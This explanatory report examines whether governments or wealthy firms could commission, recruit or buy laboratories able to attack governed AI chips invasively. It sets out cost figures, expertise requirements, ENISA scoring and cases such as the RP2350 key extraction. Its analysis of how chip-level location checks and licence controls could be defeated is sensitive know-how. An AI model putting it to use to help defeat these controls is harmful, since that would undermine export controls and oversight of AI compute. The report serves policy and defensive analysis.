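# Could states or wealthy firms buy or recruit the ability to attack secure chips invasively?

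## Invasive attacks on chips and who performs them

An invasive attack on a chip opens the chip's package and reads or alters the circuit inside. State laboratories do this work, and so do private and academic ones, which ordinarily test bank cards, find out why chips fail, or prove that one company has copied another's design. A government or wealthy company without its own laboratory might therefore try to get the ability from people who already have it, by paying them for a job, hiring them, or buying the firm that employs them.

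The prospect matters most for AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models. The United States restricts their export to China, and lawmakers and researchers want the chips to help enforce such limits. Some proposals would have a chip report its location, and more ambitious ones would have it refuse to run without a licence. A "governed AI chip" is any AI chip with built-in functions that report, restrict or license its use. The weakness of the idea is that whoever holds such a chip can take it apart.

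### How invasive attacks differ from other attacks

Attacks on secure chips usually aim to extract a cryptographic key, a secret number the chip uses to prove its identity or unlock data. Most methods of getting a key don't tamper with the silicon.

A software attack sends the chip commands or data that its designers did not foresee, and can be carried out remotely. Power analysis requires physical access to the device. The attacker measures how much current the chip draws while it uses a secret key, and infers the key from small regularities in the measurements. In fault injection, the attacker disturbs a running chip, for instance with a brief change in voltage or a flash of laser light, so that it makes a useful mistake such as skipping a check. In an invasive attack, a laboratory exposes and images the silicon, and may then pick up signals from the wires or change the wiring. The instrument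 most closely associated with this work is the focused ion beam (FIB), which can image a chip, cut into it and deposit material on it at nanometre scale.

An attack is invasive if the attacker reads or alters the circuit; opening the package is not enough. The boundary is a little untidy, because some laser attacks that are not classed as invasive also need an opened package.

Physical access and skill do not guarantee success. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes a well-known failure to break the IBM 4758, a sealed module that banks used to protect keys and customers' PINs. Anderson's group put a lot of effort into attacking it between 2000 and 2005 but never found a way through the hardware. He and his colleague Mike Bond instead found flaws in the commands that the banking software accepted, which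 let a programmer with access to the host computer obtain PINs or keys. Physical protection does sometimes fail. In 2018 the researcher Sergei Skorobogatov exposed a battery-powered chip inside a commercial security device while the circuit was still live, even though protective wires set in epoxy surrounded it. But the 4758 suggests that invasive attacks will not work on every chip, and that a sensible client would ask about the software first.

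### Laboratories outside the state

In 1991 IBM sorted attackers of secure hardware into three classes: "clever outsiders", "knowledgeable insiders" and, at the top, "funded organizations" that can assemble teams of specialists and give them the best instruments. IBM designed the 4758 to withstand funded organizations. Anderson later thought the scheme a bit dated, because outsiders were renting equipment that had once belonged to the top class, and that class now included commercial competitors and university security teams as well as national laboratories.

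Evaluation laboratories are the most regulated part of this private capability (the people, tools and methods for invasive attacks that exist outside state laboratories). Banks and governments that buy security chips want independent evidence that the chips resist attack, so a licensed laboratory attacks them and a certification body relies on the result. The United States licenses laboratories for its FIPS standard for cryptographic modules. European rules define what such a laboratory, called an ITSEF, must be able to do.

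Those rules require some private laboratories to maintain the skill, regardless of what their clients need in a given year. *Minimum ITSEF Requirements for Security Evaluations of Smart Cards and Similar Devices* (2023), published by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, as part of the Union's certification scheme, sets requirements for staff as well as equipment. Chip evaluators must have knowledge and experience of failure analysis, which means finding out physically why a chip has stopped working, and must be able to apply it to manipulating and probing a circuit. They must also know the published attacks, be able to adapt and combine them for the particular chip being tested, and "in principle be able to develop new ideas for such attacks".

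The equipment requirements are just as firm. The laboratory must have "unlimited access to" the tools that the attacks require and must own most of them. These include electron microscopes, probe stations, focused ion beams, lasers and power analysis instruments. Evaluators must be able to operate the equipment that the scheme classes as standard or specialised. For the rarest class, "bespoke", they may rely on trained operators, but they must understand the physics well enough to instruct them. A buyer of the capability would need both kinds of skilled person that ENISA in effect describes, one who knows what to attack and one who knows how to run the instrument.

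These requirements concern smart cards and similar devices. A data-centre AI chip is much larger and denser, so experience with bank cards will carry over only in part. The requirements prove that Europe maintains a private workforce with the right general training, but not that any laboratory in that workforce could open a current AI chip and extract a key.

Universities and research institutes attack chips mainly to build their reputations and advance the field. They publish much of what they find, so outsiders can learn a good deal about a method, but less about the practice needed to repeat it. Academic work can also have commercial ties. Anderson mentions that friendly manufacturers gave his team samples of their competitors' products to break. Nothing in his account suggests impropriety, but the arrangement resembles a commissioned attack in one important way, since an interested company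 chooses the target and someone else breaks it.

Security consultancies and reverse-engineering firms do such work for a fee. *Tamper Resistance* describes people who take products apart for lawyers to prove patent infringement. It also describes a long contest in which printer makers locked their products and independent cartridge makers worked to unlock them. Anderson considers both sides of that contest to have acted lawfully, unlike the pay-television pirates who cloned subscribers' cards. The pirates' long fight with broadcasters did much to improve the protection of smart cards. Paying someone to study a rival's chip is an old practice, and its legality depends on the purpose, the method and the country.

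Failure-analysis laboratories are easy to overlook because they don't specialize in security. They investigate why parts broke for chipmakers and electronics firms, and they routinely use electron microscopes and focused ion beams. Their staff usually lack the other half of ENISA's list: knowledge of cryptography, chip security design and how attackers think.

### Governed AI chips and the law on them

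*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), groups the checks a government might want by whether they establish where a chip is, who is using it or what they are using it for. Location checks are the most advanced. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. If a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia answers a nearby server quickly enough, it cannot be in Beijing. Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips, which can already prove their identity.

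Nvidia sells a looser version of this. Nvidia (2026) describes its Fleet Intelligence service as a small program that customers install on the servers that house the chips. It sends back data on the chips' condition, keeps an inventory and checks the integrity of their firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. It can also show where each chip is running. When the service was new, Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it cannot switch a chip off. He doubted that it would do much against smuggling because customers could decline to take part.

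That second objection has since weakened somewhat. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud companies in the region would have to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the service, so that the US Commerce Department can audit which chips they have and where. Nvidia put coverage at more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Still, most of Fleet Intelligence runs on the server. The chip contributes proof of its identity, so today's products are governed AI chips only in that limited sense.

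Licences and off-switches would be governance in the full sense, but they remain proposals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers operating licences that a firmware update might add to existing chips. A chip would have to renew its licence to keep working, and renewal could depend on its location or on a report of its activity. The paper rates this version as very unlikely to be secure against a state. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes new hardware with thousands of small security blocks distributed across the chip. To remove the control, an attacker would have to make thousands of precise edits to every chip.

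The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, is meant to help find diverted chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to none in March 2026. The committee's version does not require companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). It leaves the choice of mechanism to the Commerce Department. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as the possibilities, and expects the scheme to need about ten additional officials.

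The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has nonetheless objected to the requirements, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course track the chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this and, by Foster's account, put nothing in writing. But its decision on 30 November to impose tracking on some customers makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least by software.

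In early December 2026 the Act was close to passage but not yet law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The final text was not yet public, but her sources said the bill had changed little.

If enacted, the Chip Security Act would introduce its requirements slowly. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) is by a self-declared amateur but quotes the committee's text at length. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a first security mechanism, using techniques that are feasible on the day the Act takes effect. It would then have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, if it chose to. On that schedule,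 American law might require nothing beyond audits and simple tracking until about the end of 2030. Companies would also have to report evidence of tampering, including attempts to disable or spoof a mechanism.

Foster is considering a stricter bill for 2027. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the bill would require a licence to run advanced processors, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

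### Why a holder of restricted chips might want the controls defeated

C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China through channels including university purchases and transshipment in Southeast Asia. Buyers like these have a reason to interfere with functions that report information or restrict what the chip does, though how strong that reason is depends on the function.

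A chip that only reports its location still computes at full speed after smugglers have moved it. The new owner can choose not to install the monitoring program, and the consequences fall mainly on the firm that was supposed to have the chip. That firm might want the chip to appear to be still at the approved site. In principle, another machine there could use a copy of the chip's key to impersonate it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says it is unclear whether current chips are secure against the physical extraction of such a key.

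An operating licence gives a chip's owner more reason to attack it, because the chip will not run without one. A company might want to recover its investment. A state might want to escape limits that a foreign government or a treaty had placed on its computing power, or to prevent anyone abroad from shutting down its data centres. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* names as the main adversary a clandestine non-state project with about $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise that wants to unlock many chips covertly. A nation-state that unlocks them openly is the harder case. Both would have the chips in their own buildings, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists lack of control over a chip's surroundings among the main obstacles to trusting its security features. It suggests tamper-evident cameras as one remedy, but these depend on the chip's holder installing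 them, which a smuggler would not do.

An attacker who could use invasive methods would not necessarily choose them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts that commercial firms trying to avoid licence costs or reporting duties will look for flaws in firmware and licence checks. It says well-funded non-state groups in permissive countries could realistically go on to physical attacks, but its examples are power analysis and voltage faults, which are both cheaper than opening the chip. Invasive attacks become attractive once designers have blocked these easier ones. Designers have made little progress on this so far. The same paper cites a RAND report which found that the security features of existing AI chips, designed for cloud customers who share hardware, do not protect the processor against physical attack.

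### The routes to a capability

Commissioning means paying an outside laboratory to carry out an attack and deliver the result, such as an extracted key. The client needs no instruments and almost no expertise, but it also learns little. It must pay again when the next generation of chips arrives, and the laboratory can accept the work only if its licence and policies allow it.

A state or firm that hires a former evaluator gains that person's years of practice, including tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. The new employer still has to find equipment, but Anderson's remark about outsiders renting it suggests that this is less of a barrier than the price of a focused ion beam implies.

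Buying a laboratory secures its staff, tools and working habits at once, provided the staff stay. It is also the route a government is most likely to influence, through investment screening, which reviews acquisitions and shareholdings on security grounds. Founding a laboratory avoids a takeover but requires hiring a team from scratch.

A front company, which hides the real client, employer or owner, can disguise any of these by placing the order with a laboratory, signing the employment contract or holding the shares. It adds no technical ability, but it can get a request past a laboratory, recruit or official who would refuse if they knew who was making it. The chip trade already has such companies, where Tom's Hardware lists shell companies among the routes that C4ADS traced for restricted processors going to China.

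There appears to be no public case of a commissioned invasive attack on a governed AI chip. The evidence for this is weak, because it rests on the lack of any mention in coverage of chip smuggling and in the design proposals, not on a dedicated search. Both parties to such a contract would also want to keep it secret. There has been little to attack so far, because the chips now on sale will run for anyone who plugs them in.

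## What an attack capability consists of and what it costs

To open a secure chip and extract a key, a laboratory needs skilled people, instruments, knowledge of how the chip works, copies of the chip, and time. European certifiers score all five when they judge how hard an attack is, and their scores help show which of these a client could buy. A client can buy samples and instrument time fairly easily, but can get expertise only through the few people who have it.

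### How certifiers score an attack

Certifiers call the score an attack potential, and a higher score means a harder attack. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) sets out the scoring rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) applies version 2 of these rules to certifications begun on or after 29 December 2025. The figures below come from the February 2025 text.

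The rules split an attack into identification, working it out the first time, and exploitation, repeating it on another copy of the chip. ENISA assumes that whoever works out the attack writes step-by-step instructions and that someone else follows them. It acknowledges that this is a worst case, since rival criminal groups may not share what they learn. The assumption is realistic for a client that pays a laboratory, because the instructions could be part of what it buys.

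A group of industry experts agreed on the points, and there is no way to convert them into euros. Evaluators also estimate much of what they score, because they rarely spend more than three months attacking a product. They must rate how hard the attack would be for an outsider, leaving aside any procedures that only their own laboratory has. A laboratory that has attacked similar chips before will often find the job easier than the score suggests, and a client who hires it benefits from that experience.

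### What money can and cannot buy

Samples are the easiest of the five to get. The rules give no points to an attack that uses fewer than ten, and anyone who wants to defeat the controls on AI chips presumably has some already. But data-centre AI processors typically sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, so a laboratory that ruins several while learning may spend more on chips than on instruments.

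Practice samples are harder to get. Manufacturers often lend evaluators special copies of a chip that run test software or contain keys the evaluators already know, so they can check whether an attack has read the right value. An outsider would have to steal these copies or persuade an employee to hand them over. The rules add as many as nine points for an attack that depends on such copies, if the manufacturer never lets them leave its premises. When the manufacturer installs the keys in an AI chip before selling it, an ordinary buyer has nothing equivalent to practise on.

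Getting the equipment depends mostly on money. ENISA classes tools costing up to €10,000 as standard, those up to €200,000 as specialised, and anything above that as bespoke. High-end focused ion beams and electron microscopes are bespoke, while simpler models of both are specialised. A client need not own these tools, and an evaluator may put an instrument in a lower class if attackers could easily rent it. ENISA believes that manufacturers control most of the second-hand market, which would make it harder to buy instruments without attracting attention but would do little to stop someone from renting them by the hour.

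Money is less reliable for overcoming time limits. A client can pay for longer hours and more staff, but cannot delay the date when the result stops being useful. ENISA illustrates this with two cards. One contains only its own key, which the issuer cancels within days of hearing that the card is lost, so an attack that takes a week is worthless. The other contains a key that works across the whole system, so an attack may be worthwhile even if it takes a year. Similarly, a slow attack on a chip that reports its location gains little if the manufacturer can detect a copied key and revoke it quickly.

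The score for knowledge of the target depends on how closely the manufacturer guards the information. Public information scores zero, documents that customers receive under a non-disclosure agreement score two, and design data that only a few individuals may see scores nine, the maximum. Such design data may be hard to use outside the manufacturer, because interpreting it requires the manufacturer's own software. ENISA expects that getting the useful parts would take so much effort that the manufacturer would probably notice, even if an insider helped. A client could instead pay a laboratory to work out the design from the chip itself, which takes more time and expertise but doesn't require the restricted data.

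Designers of governed AI chips may deliberately give up some of this secrecy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Petrie and colleagues for a separate processor, sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure, that would supervise everything going into and out of the AI chip. They recommend building it from open-source security designs, which would let friendly researchers find mistakes early but would also give attackers the plans from the start.

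Expertise is the part of an attack capability that is hardest to get with money alone. In ENISA's scheme, a "proficient" attacker can follow a prepared procedure and adjust settings as the manual describes. An "expert" can devise or adapt attacks, or operate tools that nobody can learn from a manual alone. ENISA counts the focused ion beam among those tools. Running it takes extensive expertise, even for an attack that is simple, well established and well described. The scoring system therefore accounts for tacit knowledge, which written instructions do not replace. An attack scores five points for expertise if it takes an expert to identify, and another four if it still takes an expert to repeat.

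In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 papers on reverse-engineering hardware. They note that the best settings for an electron microscope differ from one instrument to another, even for the same layer of the same chip, and that poor settings produce poor images. They also tried to reproduce the main results behind 30 published sets of tools and data, and succeeded with only seven. The failures came from missing files and reference data, and all the available software ran, so they aren't further evidence of unwritten skill. But a newcomer working only from published papers would lack both the data and the practice needed.

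ENISA concludes that using the most expensive tools efficiently requires either very long experience or hiring an operator along with the machine, and that only a small number of experts do this work. University laboratories may offer access to an instrument, but ENISA considers the expertise still difficult to obtain. A rich client can therefore hire experts, but there are few of them, they may refuse, and others might notice their absence from their usual work.

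### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory attacks a chip using only public information about it. Developing the attack takes more than a month, experts from different fields, several kinds of bespoke instrument and fewer than ten chips. Repeating it takes less than a week, one expert and one bespoke instrument.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Over a month: 5 | Under a week: 4 |
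| Expertise | Multiple experts: 7 | Expert: 4 |
| Knowledge of the chip | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Fewer than ten: 0 | Fewer than ten: 0 |
| Equipment | Multiple bespoke: 7 | Bespoke: 6 |
| **Total** | **19** | **14** |

The two totals add up to 33, which falls in the highest band in section 4.8 of the rules, High (31 and above). If no one can find an easier attack, the chip counts as resistant to attackers with high attack potential. The lower bands are Moderate (25 to 30), Enhanced-Basic (21 to 24) and Basic (16 to 20).

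If every chip of that type shares the same key, nobody needs to attack another chip once the laboratory has extracted the key from one, so the attack earns no points for exploitation. The score falls to 19, in the Basic band. However, under another ENISA rule, an attack using bespoke equipment should rate as at least Moderate. The two rules give different ratings, since 19 is six points short of the Moderate band, but under either one the chip drops out of the highest band.

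The laboratory's work on the first chip is as hard as before and needs the same people and instruments. But the client can now compromise every chip of that type for the price of attacking one.

Like the laboratory requirements, these rules were written for smart cards. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, complains that certifiers use the method where it was never meant to be used because they lack accepted alternatives. He chairs the group on attacks at GlobalPlatform, an industry body that certifies secure chips and software. He points out that smart cards often protect shared keys, so losing one key is catastrophic for a whole class of devices. Many larger processors give each device its own key, so an attacker who extracts one breaks only that device, unless they find an easy way to recover the others. O'Donoghue adds that the method barely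 considers attacks made up of several parts, which a well-funded client might use to defeat a complicated chip.

A score for an AI chip would therefore be an analogy at best, but giving every chip its own key would still make attacking many chips harder. In the example above, separate keys add 14 points, because each further chip again requires an expert, an expensive instrument and several days.

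### What the RP2350 challenge cost

Prices for invasive attacks are rarely public. The best recent figures come from a contest over the RP2350, a small microcontroller that Raspberry Pi launched in August 2024. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports that the company offered $10,000 to the first person to retrieve a secret value from the chip's permanent memory within a month. When nobody succeeded, the company raised the prize to $20,000 and gave contestants until the end of 2024. It received four valid entries and paid the full prize for each, $80,000 in total.

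Only one winning entry was invasive, and it came from a five-person team at IOActive, a security consultancy. The other winners used fault injection, and two of them were independent researchers. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by winners and another researcher, describes five attacks that worked despite the chip's defences against injected faults. Raspberry Pi said afterwards that it had overestimated the cost and complexity of injecting faults with a laser. A client who wanted only the secret would not have needed a focused ion beam.

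The invasive entry is still the useful one here, because its makers published estimates of time and cost. *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an attacker with the right equipment could extract the contents of the memory "in a matter of days". It expects a skilled attacker to need one or two weeks to work out the process on practice chips, and then one or two days for each target chip. A focused ion beam machine costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy and tens of thousands a year to run, but an attacker could rent one at a university laboratory for about $200 an hour, or about $400 to $600 with a trained operator. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives the same range for machine and operator, but expects the attack to take several days per chip.

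At these rates, the bill would be modest. If the instrument and its operator were busy for 40 hours a week during the first one or two weeks, they would cost between $16,000 and $48,000. Each later chip would cost roughly $3,000 to $10,000, based on IOActive's estimate of the time needed. The first range probably overstates instrument time, since some of the work is done away from the instrument. Neither range includes the security specialists' fees, which could well exceed the cost of the instrument. Buying an instrument would make little sense for a handful of chips, because $400,000 would pay for 2,000 hours of use at $200 an hour, or about a year of working days.

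The estimates deserve some caution, partly because both companies sell hardware security products or services and so have a commercial reason to show that such attacks are affordable. IOActive's figure of one or two weeks is its estimate for a skilled attacker, and its own team may have taken longer, counting dead ends. Marius Muench, who won with a fault attack, described his entry as a project of several months. Raspberry Pi wrote that IOActive had "(almost)" demonstrated extraction, because the first version of the attack could read only the combined value of two neighbouring memory cells. Raspberry Pi suggested a way of storing keys that this version could not read.

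The prize is a poor guide to what a secret commission would cost. The contestants had the manufacturer's permission and could publish their work, which for a consultancy or an academic may be worth more than $20,000. A client who wanted the same work done secretly on another company's product could not offer permission or publication.

IOActive's result overturned a common belief that antifuse memory was secure. The memory's supplier had advertised its contents as "virtually impossible" to detect by physical attack. In *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues say that manufacturers had claimed for years that it was highly secure, and that the claim is untrue. The team of five consisted of two security consultants, the director of the company's silicon laboratory, a laboratory technician and a semiconductor engineer. Between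 them they had both kinds of expertise that European rules require of an evaluation laboratory, and they already worked together at the same company.

Scored roughly with ENISA's tables, this attack would get 29 points, near the top of the Moderate band. Identification would get 3 points for taking less than a month, 7 for needing multiple experts and 5 for needing a bespoke tool. Exploitation would get 4 for taking less than a week, 4 for needing an expert and 6 for the tool. If an evaluator classed the ion beam as only "specialised" because it can be rented, the total would be 25, still Moderate. So an attack that certifiers would treat as fairly demanding can cost tens of thousands of dollars in instrument time. A state or a company that runs data centres could easily pay that, so its obstacle is assembling the team.

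### From a 40-nanometre microcontroller to an AI chip

The RP2350 is an easy target compared with a modern AI processor. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, makes it on a 40-nanometre process, and the chip measures about 5.5 square millimetres. Leading AI chips are made on processes labelled 5 nanometres or smaller. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

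Karadağ and colleagues find a widening gap between the chips that academics study and the processes that industry now uses. They put the cost of the equipment for preparing and imaging samples in the millions of dollars, well above the price of the single instrument in IOActive's estimate. They say these costs concentrate practical use of the skill in national security and supply-chain assurance. Their comparison with industry covers only published research, however. State laboratories and chipmakers have good reason to examine current products and little reason to report how well they do it, so their unpublished work could be far ahead.

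Some imaging work spans several generations of chips. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) cites a study presented in 2023 that searched for malicious changes in chips from four manufacturing generations, as well as research on imaging chips in three dimensions without destroying them. Such work suggests that the basic skills carry over from one generation to the next, but it doesn't show whether a laboratory could extract a key from a leading-edge chip. A key may exist only as an electrical state, which doesn't appear in images of the circuit's layout and which careless preparation of the chip would destroy.

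*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) finds that the means of attacking hardware, including focused ion beams, are becoming more sophisticated and more accessible. However, larger chips can be harder to attack, and advanced packaging makes it harder to locate a particular security feature. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) puts the precision of ion-beam instruments at about 2.5 nanometres, which leaves a comfortable margin on a 40-nanometre chip but a much smaller one on the newest chips.

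How much of this difficulty attackers face depends on what they want. Reconstructing the whole circuit of an H100 would be an enormous task, but IOActive needed access only to the small area that stored the secret and could ignore damage elsewhere. If an AI chip kept its key in a similar memory, its 80 billion transistors might protect the key less than one would expect from their number. Zonenberg thinks the technique should apply broadly to memories of this type, but when Raspberry Pi announced the results, his team had not tested it on other designs or manufacturing processes.

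IOActive's attack also leaves the chip unusable. That is acceptable if the key is a shared secret, or if the client wants to impersonate the chip somewhere else. The attack doesn't help a company that wants to run its own processors without a licence if each has a different key. To remove such a control physically, a laboratory would have to alter the circuit and keep the processor working, which is far more delicate than reading a memory. The proposal to spread thousands of security blocks across the chip is meant to make this harder still.

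Phone processors are a closer comparison than microcontrollers because they are complex chips made on advanced processes. In 2021, *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* put the cost of an ion-beam attack at $100,000 or more and found that nobody had publicly disclosed one against a phone processor. Secrecy could partly explain this. But phones hold valuable secrets and are easy to buy, so the lack of public examples is some evidence that their processors are harder to attack this way than simple chips.

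The RP2350 figures are best treated as a lower bound for an AI chip. A client should expect to pay for more specialised instruments, a longer identification phase and expensive samples. The size of the increase is unknown, but even a hundredfold rise would leave the instrument cost within reach of a government or a large company. Probably far fewer people have worked on chips this advanced than could repeat the RP2350 attack, and a bigger budget doesn't quickly increase their number.

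### Whether AI systems reduce the expertise needed

AI could make the expertise needed for invasive attacks less scarce. The clearest evidence comes from image analysis, where software already replaces many hours of skilled labour. To reconstruct a circuit, analysts have to identify the wires and transistors in a very large number of microscope images. Karadağ and colleagues recount that people once did this by crawling over printed images, and later with annotation software. As transistor counts rose, manual work became impractical, and researchers have gradually moved to machine learning.

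According to the same review, one deep-learning method for cleaning up images needs retraining for every new set of images, and researchers have few shared datasets and benchmarks, partly because of unresolved legal constraints on sharing. A laboratory with a private archive of images from earlier jobs may therefore get more out of machine learning than a newcomer with the same software. If so, AI would strengthen existing laboratories at least as much as new competitors.

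General-purpose AI agents, which can plan and carry out long tasks on a computer, might contribute more. They could search the literature, write analysis software or help interpret a recovered circuit. These tasks belong mainly to identification. They also bear directly on the scoring, because ENISA lets evaluators count complex analysis software as bespoke equipment if nobody can buy it. If an agent can write such software in a few days, the extra points for it become hard to justify. Certifiers have begun to consider this. O'Donoghue lists agentic AI as a "new topic" in a discussion of how long attacks take, but he is writing about finding flaws in software and doesn't estimate the effect.

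There is much less evidence on the physical work. No published trial seems to have tested whether an AI assistant enables less experienced people to prepare a chip or operate a focused ion beam for an attack. Advice from an AI system might shorten the training, and automated instruments might need less skill to run. But mistakes at this stage destroy samples, and ENISA's experts rate the ion beam as a tool for experts even with a good written procedure. The papers that Karadağ and colleagues reviewed date from December 2025 or earlier, so they would not capture any effect of the much more capable agents that appeared in 2026.

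For now, AI probably lowers the cost of analysing a chip more than the cost of handling one. It may also reduce demand for invasive attacks if agents become good at finding flaws in firmware.

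## Paying a laboratory or consultancy to attack a chip

Commissioning an attack requires less of a client than any other route. Unlike most of the paid work that laboratories already do on chips, it lacks the chip maker's agreement.

The maker usually pays for an evaluation and supplies samples and documents. A public bounty such as the RP2350 prize also has the maker's consent. In a patent dispute, a rival pays for the teardown and the maker has no say, but the laboratory delivers evidence for lawyers rather than a way to defeat the chip. Commissioning an attack is most like buying a finished exploit, except that the client chooses the target. The seller of a finished exploit develops the working attack on its own initiative and may sell it to several buyers.

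| Transaction | Who pays | Maker's consent | What the payer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Usually the maker | Yes | A report that supports a certificate |
| Public bounty | The maker | Yes | Knowledge of a flaw |
| Patent teardown | A rival or patent holder | No | Evidence for a court or a negotiation |
| Finished exploit | Any buyer the seller accepts | No | A working method, perhaps one of several copies |
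| Commissioning | The client | No | A key or method for a target it chose |

A laboratory can have the consent of a chip's owner without the consent of its maker. A company that has bought AI processors can truthfully tell a laboratory that it owns them, and many laboratories would find that reassuring.

A client who commissions an attack needs a laboratory that is able and willing to do the work. The work must be lawful where the laboratory operates, or at least not so clearly illegal that the laboratory refuses, and the result must stay secret for as long as the client needs. The client has to find only one such laboratory, so a refusal by most of the industry would not protect a chip.

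### Laboratories that could do the work

IOActive's attack on the RP2350 showed that a private team can extract a secret from a simple chip. Two other cases suggest what outside specialists can do against harder targets, although neither was an AI chip.

The first concerns the IronKey, an encrypted USB drive that erases its contents after ten wrong passwords. Stefan Thomas, a programmer, had lost the password to one that held 7,002 bitcoin, and he had two guesses left. Unciphered, a company that recovers locked cryptocurrency, read about him in the *New York Times* in 2021 and decided to break the IronKey. Unciphered's *Project* reports that the company succeeded after a year's work by cryptographers, reverse engineers, hardware experts and mathematicians. Its method usually allows an attacker to test passwords away from the drive, where the limit of ten no longer applies. The company says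 it has repeated the attack thousands of times on dozens of devices.

The drive was well protected. Unciphered notes in *An Open Letter To Stefan Thomas* that the drive is rated at level 3 of the American FIPS 140-2 standard, and says the company spent millions of dollars on its technology and legal preparations. According to TechSpot, the team bought every old IronKey it could find, examined the drives with CT scanners and built a three-dimensional model of the part that guards the secrets. TechSpot describes the finished method as non-destructive. Because a CT scanner sees inside a chip without opening it, the case is a borderline example of an invasive attack. It is still good evidence that at least one private company besides IOActive can assemble the necessary mix of skills.

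Nobody had commissioned the work. Unciphered chose the target, broke it and then offered its services to Thomas, who declined because he was already working with another team. He added that the team might subcontract Unciphered. The drive's contents were worth about $240 million at the time, which explains why a company would spend so much without a client. No single AI chip offers a comparable reward, so a laboratory would probably want someone else to pay for the attack, and a state or a large data-centre company could afford to.

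The second case did have a client, the FBI. In December 2015 it seized the iPhone of one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting but could not unlock it. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. In February 2016 the government obtained a court order requiring Apple to help, and Apple resisted. The following month an outside company opened the phone. The purchase is unusually well documented, although the company used software flaws rather than an invasive attack.

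The U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements Concerning its Capabilities* (2018) reconstructs how the FBI found its supplier. The unit that examines phones for criminal cases had looked for a method and failed to find one. A separate unit, which handled classified techniques, had its own vendors. On 11 February its chief learned at a managers' meeting that his colleagues were stuck. He knew that one vendor had been working on such a method for many months and was almost 90 percent finished, so he asked it to give the job priority. The vendor presented a possible solution on 16 March and demonstrated it to the FBI's leaders on 20 March. The FBI had access to the phone by 28 March.

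The deal falls between commissioning an exploit and buying a finished one, because the vendor had started work on its own initiative and the FBI's request only sped it up. The five weeks between request and result are therefore a poor guide to how long a new commission would take. The case is better evidence of the value of contacts. One FBI unit had searched for about ten weeks without success, while another in the same division already knew whom to call. A state or company new to this market would start in the first unit's position, and might not recognise a capable supplier when it found one.

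Estimates of what the FBI paid to hack the San Bernardino iPhone fell over time. James Comey, then the FBI's director, suggested a figure above $1.3 million. Fortune's *The FBI Paid Less Than People Thought to Hack the San Bernardino* (2016) carried a Reuters report that it was under $1 million, and Courthouse News' *FBI Paid $900K to Break Into Terror Couple's IPhone* reported that a senator later put it at $900,000. The method worked only on what Comey called "a narrow slice of phones", which did not include the iPhone 5s or 6s.

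The instrument time for IOActive's attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars, which is small compared with these sums. Most of the money in both cases probably went on skilled people and on months of work that might have failed. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, $900,000 pays for one specialist for three years. An invasive attack on a leading AI chip could well need more than that, and no public case proves that any private laboratory can carry one out.

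### What a laboratory's licence forbids

Evaluation laboratories operate under licence, and one might expect the licence to rule out hostile work. Before a certification body licenses a laboratory to evaluate security products, an accreditation body must confirm that the laboratory meets ISO/IEC 17025, the general international standard for testing laboratories. Under the EU's scheme, a national authority must also authorise any laboratory that tests products for the "high" assurance level, which is meant to withstand skilled and well-funded attackers. The laboratory must first prove that it has the expertise and can protect sensitive information.

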